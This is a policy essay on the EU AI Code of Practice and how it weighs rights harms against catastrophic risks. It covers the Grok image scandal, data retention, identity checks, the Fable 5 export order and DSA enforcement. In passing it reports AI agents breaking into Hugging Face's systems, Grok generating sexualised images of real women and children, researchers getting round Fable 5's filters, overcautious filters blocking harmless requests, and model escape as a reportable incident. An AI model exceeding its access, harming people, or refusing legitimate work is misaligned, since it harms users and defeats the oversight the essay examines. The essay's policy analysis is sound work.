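In *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission, 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups (2025) answered two further arguments for the third draft. One was that companies would find the Code easier to follow if it resembled their existing safety frameworks. The other was that risks to rights are clearer once a model is part of a product, so the firm that builds or uses the product should assess them.

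The last argument is strong in the case of discrimination. A model might write slightly less enthusiastic references for women than for men, but whether this is illegal discrimination depends on who uses the references and for what. The bank in the earlier example can test its loan software on the files of past borrowers, whereas the model's developer doesn't know that the bank exists. It is also hard to set a capability threshold for discrimination, because discrimination is a tendency rather than an ability. A developer can define the point at which a model could replace a weapons expert, but nearly every model is able to discriminate.

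The argument about existing frameworks is much weaker, because if the Code follows what companies already assess, their past choices determine what the law requires of them. The open letter points out that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights or child sexual abuse material.

### Objections from both sides

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had objected from the start. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft neglected well-evidenced risks to rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Its fuller reply to the drafters came a week after the third draft. In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the group went through the laws that were supposed to fill the gap:

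- **The AI Act's rules for systems.** Many products built on a frontier model are not high-risk, so most of these rules don't apply to them. The provider of a high-risk product must manage only risks that it can reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information, which may not include a bias in the underlying model.
- **The GDPR.** Regulators were still working out case by case how it applies to AI models.
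- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

CDT added that the draft required developers to tell downstream firms very little about their training data. Suppose the bank builds its loan software on a frontier model that rates people with certain surnames as less reliable. The bank may find the bias by testing, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it can only work around the problem or buy another model. Every other firm that uses the model has to find the same bias for itself.

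*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) makes a similar point about child sexual abuse material. Researchers found such material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, but only because the dataset was open to outsiders. Most datasets are not, so often only the developer can check and clean them. The developer is therefore better placed than any downstream firm to deal with part of this risk.

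In March 2025, Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act and a former Spanish minister who had represented national governments in the negotiations also objected to the third draft in a public letter. They argued that a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach, even if it doesn't come from advanced capabilities. Both Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues and the open letter cite their letter.

These protests were not independent of one another. Lazaro Cabrera works at CDT's European office, which signed the open letter, and Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they had wanted, but courts interpret a law mainly from its text, not from what legislators say about it a year later.

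Hugging Face argued instead, in *EU AI Act* (2025), that the list was too long. It accepted cyberattacks as a concrete risk but thought science did not yet support making the other three compulsory. It saw no immediate biological risk from current models and no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in online misinformation, and it described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. Small developers who relied on established science would therefore have no way to prove that they had been careful enough.

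The remark about science fiction is less convincing now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems sixteen months later. The drafters had a reason to include risks with thin evidence, because the Code endorses the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. They left out discrimination because they did not think it was specific to frontier models, not because evidence was lacking.

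### What the AI Act's definition supports

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.
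3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model to the products built on it.

This wording favours the drafters. Reach appears only in the second condition, as one of two reasons why an impact may be significant. A harm that comes from reach alone doesn't meet the first condition, so it doesn't fit the definition.

Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, supports the critics' position. Its examples of systemic risk include "harmful bias and discrimination" and harm to privacy, and it states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators took nearly all of the recital from the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries issued for AI developers in October 2023. However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

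The critics' best legal argument comes from Article 51, which lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk because of its impact, even if its capabilities are not at the frontier. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues use the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 appeared to fall below the Act's threshold for computing power, but the Commission could still designate it on grounds such as its number of users. If the Commission did so because R1 had so many users, the drafters' reading would let DeepSeek ignore any harm that came only from having that many users. The legislators seem unlikely to have intended this.

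The text would make more sense on a third reading, in which a risk counts as specific to high-impact capabilities if it grows substantially as models become more capable, even if weaker models pose it too. The drafters must have meant something like this, because weaker models can also help hackers and mislead voters. Researchers could then test whether a harm to rights is systemic.

In a 2024 study cited by CDT, one kind of discrimination was stronger in larger language models. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models understood the dialect better and expressed less open racism, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. The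 study is reason enough for a company to test for discrimination before dismissing it, though it doesn't show that all discrimination grows with capability, and developers may since have reduced the effect.

### What signatories published in 2026

Outsiders can't tell whether any signatories have identified a systemic risk to fundamental rights, because they send their full reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

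The published documents suggest that such findings are rare. None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns discrimination, privacy or sexual images. OpenAI's framework for regulators gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as its example of severe harm, and even a very large privacy breach might not reach that level.

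Companies still assess such harms, but without the acceptance criteria and independent evaluators that the Code requires for a systemic risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes tests for bias and child safety, which Anthropic reports separately from its evaluations of catastrophic risk. No result on these tests would trigger the policy's stricter safeguards.

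### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post. Grok's developer, xAI, owned X at the time and had signed the Code's safety chapter five months earlier.

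The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

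Both figures are counts of images, not victims. The campaign group did not examine users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented or how many of the original photographs were already sexualised. Consent is central in rights law, where a single image made without it can violate a woman's right to private life. The American catastrophe laws would not count even 3 million images as harm, because the images killed nobody and destroyed no property.

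Regulators relied on laws about platforms and personal data. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Two weeks later the Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before adding them. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February. The Commission could not yet fine xAI under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because its powers to enforce them began only in August.

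This partly supported the Code drafters' prediction that other laws would deal with such harms. But the Digital Services Act applied only because Grok was part of a very large platform. A small company offering the same function in a separate app would have had no duty under that law to assess the risk to women's rights, as CDT had warned.

The Code might not have prevented the harm even if xAI had followed it perfectly. The image model behind the feature may not have counted as a model with systemic risk. If it did, xAI would have had to consider sexual images made without consent, because Appendix 1.1 names them. It could then have argued that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, since "nudifying" apps had existed for years and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had mentioned them in March 2025. Grok differed from those apps mainly in its reach. Anyone on X could alter a stranger's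 photograph for free with a short public request and show the result to that person's followers.

The case would easily have met the practical criteria in the second draft. xAI could have tested for this by asking Grok to undress consenting adults in a few hundred photographs and counting how often it complied. This would have taken a few days, whereas the laboratory trial on biological weapons took eight weeks and was still inconclusive. The argument that downstream firms are better placed to assess the risk also fails here, because the same company developed the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform.

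### The ban on nudifiers

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not mention nudifiers. In March 2026, after the Grok images, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a ban to their versions of the law. The final ban covers realistic sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It applies to general tools such as Grok only if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

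The ban has no minimum number of victims, requires no proof that the harm comes from a frontier model, and covers the small apps that the Digital Services Act misses. In these respects it is a typical rights law. It is also a better response to nudifiers than a longer list of systemic risks would have been, because many of the models behind such apps are far too small for the Code to cover.

A ban is practical here because hardly anyone defends the prohibited use. Legislators can't ban credit scoring or hiring software in the same way, so somebody still has to assess how often those systems treat people unfairly. The new prohibition also applies to AI systems, not to models as such. If someone downloads an image model and turns it into a nudifier, the ban is aimed at those who supply or use the finished app. The model's developer would have to assess the risk of this misuse under the Code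 only if the model was large or influential enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules and the developer decided that the risk was specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

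## What happens when preventing a catastrophe restricts rights or requires secrecy?

The ban on nudifiers affects few people with a legitimate reason to use them, but safeguards against catastrophe affect many more, because a laboratory can't tell in advance which of its millions of users might be planning an attack. It may store everyone's conversations, ask for identity documents, or keep a model from most of the public. Each of these measures can limit people's rights, so passing the proportionality test requires evidence that the measure helps and that no less restrictive one would be enough.

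Such evidence is hard to get for an event that has never happened. If a laboratory monitors its users and no biological attack follows, the monitoring may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one.

The full test applies to laws and public authorities. A laboratory that restricts its users on its own initiative mainly has to comply with data protection and discrimination law, which set similar but less demanding tests. As governments start to require these safeguards, the full test will matter more.

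### Storing users' conversations

Many businesses had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this option ended for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when the company began keeping businesses' conversations with those models for 30 days. It already stored consumers' conversations.

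Anthropic stores conversations because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the filters. A system that checks each message and then discards it can't detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

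The policy affects private life and data protection, and also freedom of expression if people start to avoid sensitive questions. Some of those affected have never used the model. If the bank in the earlier example asks the model to summarise loan files, Anthropic will hold the applicants' details for a month. The bank should then record this retention as a risk in its FRIA, even though the policy is meant as a safeguard against catastrophe.

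The evidence for the policy is a plausible account of how attacks work and some experience. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over several months, including cases in which attackers stole customers' login details. Neither announcement reports how many attacks the company found only because it had stored the data, or how many innocent conversations it flagged. Neither explains why the company needs to store the data for 30 days rather than 10.

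### Identity checks

OpenAI's Daybreak programme covers cybersecurity work that could serve either defence or attack. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants to provide identification and describe their professional use. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't comply keep ordinary access. In biology, Anthropic gives looser filters only to users it has vetted.

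The checks require people to hand over personal data, and they may exclude some researchers unfairly. A refugee may not have the required documents, and an independent researcher may have no employer to confirm what the work is for. The EU Charter protects both scientific research and equal treatment.

OpenAI argues that the checks, combined with its other safeguards, reduce misuse, but it does not expect them to prevent all of it. Physical passkeys are a sensible response to stolen passwords, but checking identity papers might not stop a foreign intelligence service, which could supply a real person with a real passport. To judge whether the checks are fair, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate applicants OpenAI rejects and whether they come disproportionately from certain countries.

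### Limits on who may use a model

In June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Selective access to a commercial product usually interferes less with rights than monitoring does, because nobody has a fundamental right to a particular product. But it can still put people at a disadvantage. A small hospital without access faces many of the same hackers as a large company with access, and has less money to defend itself.

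The evidence of danger is better here than for the other two safeguards, because a laboratory can test a model's hacking ability before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Offering Fable 5 to everyone else was also less restrictive than withholding the model altogether. However, Fable 5's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic does not say how many. It also doesn't explain how it chooses its partners.

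### What the data-retention rulings require

European judges have already considered whether a grave but uncertain threat can justify surveillance of everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) struck down the directive on telecoms records. The court held that storing the records interfered with private life even if nobody suffered any inconvenience. It found that the system was not unsuitable just because some criminals could avoid it by communicating anonymously, but that even the fight against terrorism did not in itself make the system necessary.

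The Court objected to the number of people covered and to the lack of objective criteria for choosing how long companies had to keep the records, which could be between 6 and 24 months. It also objected that the directive did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand and made no exception for people with a duty of professional secrecy.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a set of cases from France and Belgium, several governments argued that national security put their surveillance rules outside the relevant EU law. The CJEU disagreed and held that states may not routinely require general storage of communications records. But a state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited period, renewable if the threat continues. A court or an independent body with binding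 powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards work.

The size of the threat therefore matters, but not as it does in an expected-loss calculation. In 2014 the Court objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime. In 2020 it accepted that a serious enough threat to national security can establish that link for everyone. But the state must first have "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that the threat exists. It could hardly meet this condition by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of deaths.

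The Court set further conditions for automated screening of everyone's records. The criteria must be reliable and not discriminate. Because screening always makes some mistakes, a human must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

States may, however, require companies to keep all users' names and addresses indefinitely, even to fight minor crime, provided that nobody can use them to learn about a person's communications. This suggests that an identity check alone would be fairly easy to justify. The check would be much harder to justify if the laboratory linked a person's passport to a month of stored conversations.

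The exception has proved easy to stretch. France's highest administrative court relied on it in 2021 to keep general storage in place, and the government has renewed its one-year order several times. *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, by Rojszczak, criticises the French court for distorting the Court of Justice's position. The Irish lawyers Charleton and O'Connor instead criticise the Court of Justice, arguing that its rulings shield criminals and obstruct searches for missing people.

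### Would the 30-day rule pass?

If the EU required every frontier laboratory to store conversations for 30 days, as Anthropic does, the interference would begin when a laboratory stored a conversation, whether or not anyone read it. It would be more serious than in the telecoms cases, because the laboratory would keep what people wrote, not just when and to whom. The Court found in 2014 that the directive respected the essence of private life partly because it did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications. A law that gave the police general access to conversations would therefore probably fail before the Court weighed its benefits against the interference. A law that required storage by a company whose staff normally can't read the data would have a better chance of being upheld, but the outcome is uncertain.

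Preventing a biological attack or the collapse of a power grid is clearly a legitimate aim and serious enough to count as national security, while preventing ordinary fraud is not serious enough. The law would have to separate the two, because the Court does not let authorities use records kept for national security to prosecute ordinary crimes.

The government would also have to show that the threat is real. This would be easier for cyberattacks, which already happen, than for AI-assisted biological attacks, where the evidence comes mostly from tests of what models can do. A court might accept those tests as proof of a foreseeable threat, especially if independent experts had repeated them.

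The law would probably pass the suitability step. A careful attacker could switch to a model that runs on a private computer, but the Court did not treat criminals' access to alternatives as a reason to reject the telecoms directive.

Necessity would be the hardest step, partly because the laboratories have developed less intrusive methods. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across conversations while the customer keeps the data. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic then announced a similar option for businesses, in which automated systems warn the customer and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until that option is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention.

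A judge would ask why the law must cover everyone if Anthropic can exempt some customers. The company could reply that a regulated bank is a smaller risk than an anonymous account, and that warning the customer is useless if the customer is the attacker. Both points are reasonable, but they support storing only riskier users' conversations. Anthropic could answer the judge better with an experiment that compared how many simulated attacks each method caught.

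The milder methods may also conflict with the Court's demand for human review. Suppose 10 million people use a model and 10 of them are planning an attack. A very good system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 will be correct. If staff read the flagged conversations, they invade those people's privacy. If they don't, the laboratory may close innocent people's accounts because of a machine's mistake. OpenAI lets customers choose to share their data when they appeal, but then a person reviews the case only after the penalty.

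The law would then need an end date and an independent reviewer. Anthropic's one-month storage period is much shorter than the directive's six-month minimum, but its rule has no expiry date, and the company decides which models it covers. A law that copied the rule would probably fail for these reasons alone. A law would have a fair chance if it limited storage to riskier uses, expired unless parliament renewed it, and let a court check the evidence.

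### Who gets to see the evidence?

People can challenge a safeguard only if they know something about how it works and why it exists. ENNHRI, the network of European human rights institutions, wants deployers to publish their FRIA findings in public registers, because people who can't see them may not know they have a complaint. It accepts exceptions for trade secrets and national security but wants authorities to interpret them narrowly. It also cites a Rotterdam assessment that concluded the city should not use a fraud-detection system, because of doubts that the system could be transparent and lawful enough.

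A laboratory can't be fully open about dangerous capabilities. Publishing every question in a test of bioweapons knowledge, along with the model's best answers, would give attackers instructions. Publishing the exact rules of a misuse filter would help people get around it. But a laboratory can often publish a result without the dangerous details, as Anthropic did when it reported that its three chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1.

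| | Who holds the full document | What the public sees | What the publisher may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRIA under the AI Act** | The deployer and the market surveillance authority | Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database. Banks and insurers need not publish anything. | Entries by police and migration authorities are not public. |
| **EU Code, Measure 10.2** | The laboratory and the AI Office | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
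| **California's SB 53** | The developer, which must keep redacted material for five years | The safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

The EU's rules give officials more information, since signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. California's rules are better for the public in one respect. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it was and explain why it was removed, as far as it safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. However, both sets of rules protect commercial secrets as well as dangerous information, and a company may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing result by describing it as dangerous.

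The rules for FRIAs fall well short of what ENNHRI wants. Rights assessments are often secret too, with less justification. An applicant can't read the bank's assessment, even though it contains nothing that would help anyone make a weapon.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can be more secretive than laboratories. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

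The government did not publish the order or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's filters.

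Anthropic later explained that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still built a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

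On these facts the order looks excessive. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and a better filter was a milder remedy than a worldwide shutdown. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), part of the legal basis concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. But most of these facts come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had intelligence that it couldn't share.

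Congress learned little more at a House hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not gone through a review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the government's evaluation, the public can't tell whether CAISI changed its assessment, whether other evidence outweighed its tests, or whether Anthropic's account is incomplete.

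Urgency could explain why the government acted first and gave its reasons later, but it doesn't explain continued secrecy once Anthropic had blocked the technique. The next developer may not know what to expect either, because the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

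### Auditors, closed hearings and summaries

Vetted auditors can examine material that is too dangerous to publish. They are most useful for technical questions, such as whether Fable 5 gave the Amazon researchers more help than weaker models would have. But they usually depend on the company for access, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. An auditor testing whether a model helps bioweapon makers may also never ask whether identity checks exclude refugees.

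Human rights institutions are better placed to ask that. ENNHRI counts at least 15 that can request documents under Article 77 of the AI Act. But this power covers high-risk systems such as the bank's software, so they can't use it to get a laboratory's report on a frontier model.

A judge can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing. The leading EU case is *Kadi II* (2013), about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because of alleged links to terrorism. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled at least to a summary of the reasons, and that judges must be able to check the evidence behind them. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges decide without it. The businessman won because none of the allegations had enough support.

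Britain also uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that person. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must therefore know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

A closed hearing would have suited the June order well. A judge could have read the Amazon report and heard from CAISI and Anthropic within days, without telling anyone else how to get around the filters. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls within weeks. Closed hearings are less useful to ordinary users, who may never learn that a reviewer has read their conversations and so have no reason to go to court.

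A laboratory could help these users by publishing, every six months, how many conversations its systems flagged, how many its staff read, how many accounts it closed and how many appeals succeeded. It could also report how many serious attacks it found only because it had stored the data. An attacker would learn very little from these totals, but they would provide much of the evidence missing from the case for the 30-day rule. Because the laboratory would be reporting on itself, an auditor with access to the full records would have to confirm the figures.

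## Can one regulatory process meet both standards?

An auditor who checked a laboratory's figures on flagged conversations would learn how well the monitoring catches attackers and how often it exposes innocent people's messages. The same records are evidence about both kinds of harm, which is a good reason to assess the two together. Several governments already assess rights and safety in one process, though mostly for harms much smaller than a pandemic.

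### Four groups of risks in one report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best place to look, because companies have had to publish their assessments. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess four groups of risks every year:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

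A platform must reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, according to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

The four groups have equal weight in law, but the evidence about rights is thin. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) reviews reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and finds that none covered all the rights in the EU Charter. YouTube's discussion of privacy covered outsiders' access to data but not the profiling behind its own advertising. TikTok rated fundamental rights as a whole "medium", so a reader can't tell whether many people lose a little privacy or a few people lose their freedom to speak.

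ECNL found no serious discussion of reversed moderation decisions in YouTube's or TikTok's risk assessment, though both companies had data on them. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints from users and reversed 247,357 moderation decisions. TikTok restored about 1.3 million posts after some 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98 percent accurate. TikTok's two figures are compatible, because people mostly complain when they think the platform got it wrong, and a platform that removed 100 million posts with 98 percent accuracy would still remove 2 million wrongly.

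ECNL campaigns for stronger rights assessments and judged the reports against its own recommendations, so a harsh verdict was to be expected. However, Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found a similar lack of common standards. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale, so readers can't tell whether a medium risk on one platform is worse than a medium risk on another.

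A long list of risks also doesn't help if the company leaves out the product that causes them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X produced three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X's 2026 report accepts that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that X's report treats this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere.

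The DSA has been more useful where two of its aims conflict. Pornhub refuses to check every visitor's age, partly because it thinks the checks would put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. The auditor may have weighed the two interests badly, and Pornhub still hasn't introduced the checks. But the process made the company state its argument in public and required an outsider to answer it.

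### Which failures the Commission has punished

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission's first fine under the DSA, imposed on X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency duties. The Commission has since fined two online marketplaces over their risk assessments. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). A very high share of the chargers that the Commission's testers bought from Temu failed basic safety tests. Two months after the Temu fine, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced a larger one, also over illegal and unsafe products.

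These decisions are encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate frontier models, because they show that a regulator can punish a careless assessment as an offence in itself and gather its own evidence to do so. The Commission has also provisionally criticised Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms as "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta gave too little weight to outside evidence (Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). A regulator could make the same criticism of a laboratory that ignored independent tests of its model.

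The decisions are less encouraging about rights. A tester can buy a charger and see whether it overheats, but there is no equally simple test for whether a recommendation system discourages a minority from speaking. In December 2026 the Commission turned to scam advertisements, another harm it can count. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that this risk had stayed largely the same through four annual reports. The Commission may have started with the easiest cases, and its investigation of Grok is still open. But so far, the largest of these fines have been in cases where the evidence most resembles ordinary product testing.

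OpenAI will soon have to work under both systems. The European Commission has given it until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act's stricter duties, including assessing ChatGPT's effects on rights, health, elections and public security (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation covers ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for including the ordinary chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled.

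OpenAI must also assess its most capable models under the AI Act. Recital 118 reduces the overlap. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, regulators should presume that following the DSA's risk rules satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with making a biological weapon is an obvious candidate for such a risk, so OpenAI will probably still need two assessments, either of which could cover voter manipulation.

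### Two American categories become one

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, on federal agencies' own use of AI. It classed AI as "safety-impacting" if the system could significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, and as "rights-impacting" if the system was a main basis for a decision with serious consequences for a particular person or organisation. A system could be both. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact".

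| Duty | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look for discrimination and reduce it | No | Yes | No separate duty |
| Consult people outside the agency | No | Affected communities | Users and the public |
| Tell people about a decision against them | No | Yes | No |
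| Human review or appeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | No | Yes, where practicable | No |

The merger extended appeals to cover safety systems but removed three of the duties that mattered most for rights. A benefits agency no longer has a separate duty to look for discrimination or to tell a claimant that AI contributed to a refusal, although its impact assessment must still consider civil rights and privacy.

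The merger does not explain all of these changes, because the new administration opposed its predecessor's rules on equity and could have deleted them from a two-category memo just as easily. But the comparison shows that a joint category can still mention rights in its definition after losing much of the protection for them.

Neither memo changed agencies' behaviour as much as its text suggests. By December 2024, agencies had identified 227 of their more than 1,700 AI uses as rights- or safety-impacting, and had obtained extra time to comply for 206 of those 227. Most of the 2024 duties had therefore barely taken effect when the administration replaced them.

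In January 2026 *Wired* reported on Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration agents use on people they stop. The Department of Homeland Security listed the app as high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents had been using it since May 2025, but the agency had not finished its impact assessment. M-25-21 calls for the assessment before use, but it also gave agencies until April 2026 to document compliance. Under both memos, an agency's own chief AI officer could waive the requirements.

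### A wider remit and a narrower one

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. The method assesses the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system and its setting to decide how much further assessment it needs. They then consult the people it may affect and rate each possible harm by its probability, scale, scope and reversibility. Finally, they plan how to reduce the harms, and repeat the process as the system changes.

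Because HUDERIA includes democracy and the rule of law, its users have a reason to look for damage that no single victim would notice, such as courts that can no longer cope with appeals against automated decisions. This is an advantage over a FRIA. But HUDERIA contains no tests for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to use it. The treaty it supports also lets governments exempt their national security activities, which probably include some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

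In February 2025, by contrast, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now concentrates on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's work.

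There is a reasonable case for the change. A team that specialises in weapons and hacking will probably test for them better than one that also has to study discrimination, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. But developers have agreed to let the institute see models before release, and the equality regulator has no such arrangement. If the institute's testers notice that a model treats people with certain names differently, someone should be responsible for telling the regulator.

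### One incident channel, four deadlines

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* joins the two kinds of harm more closely after something has gone wrong than before. A laboratory that signs it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities, through a single procedure:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
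|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

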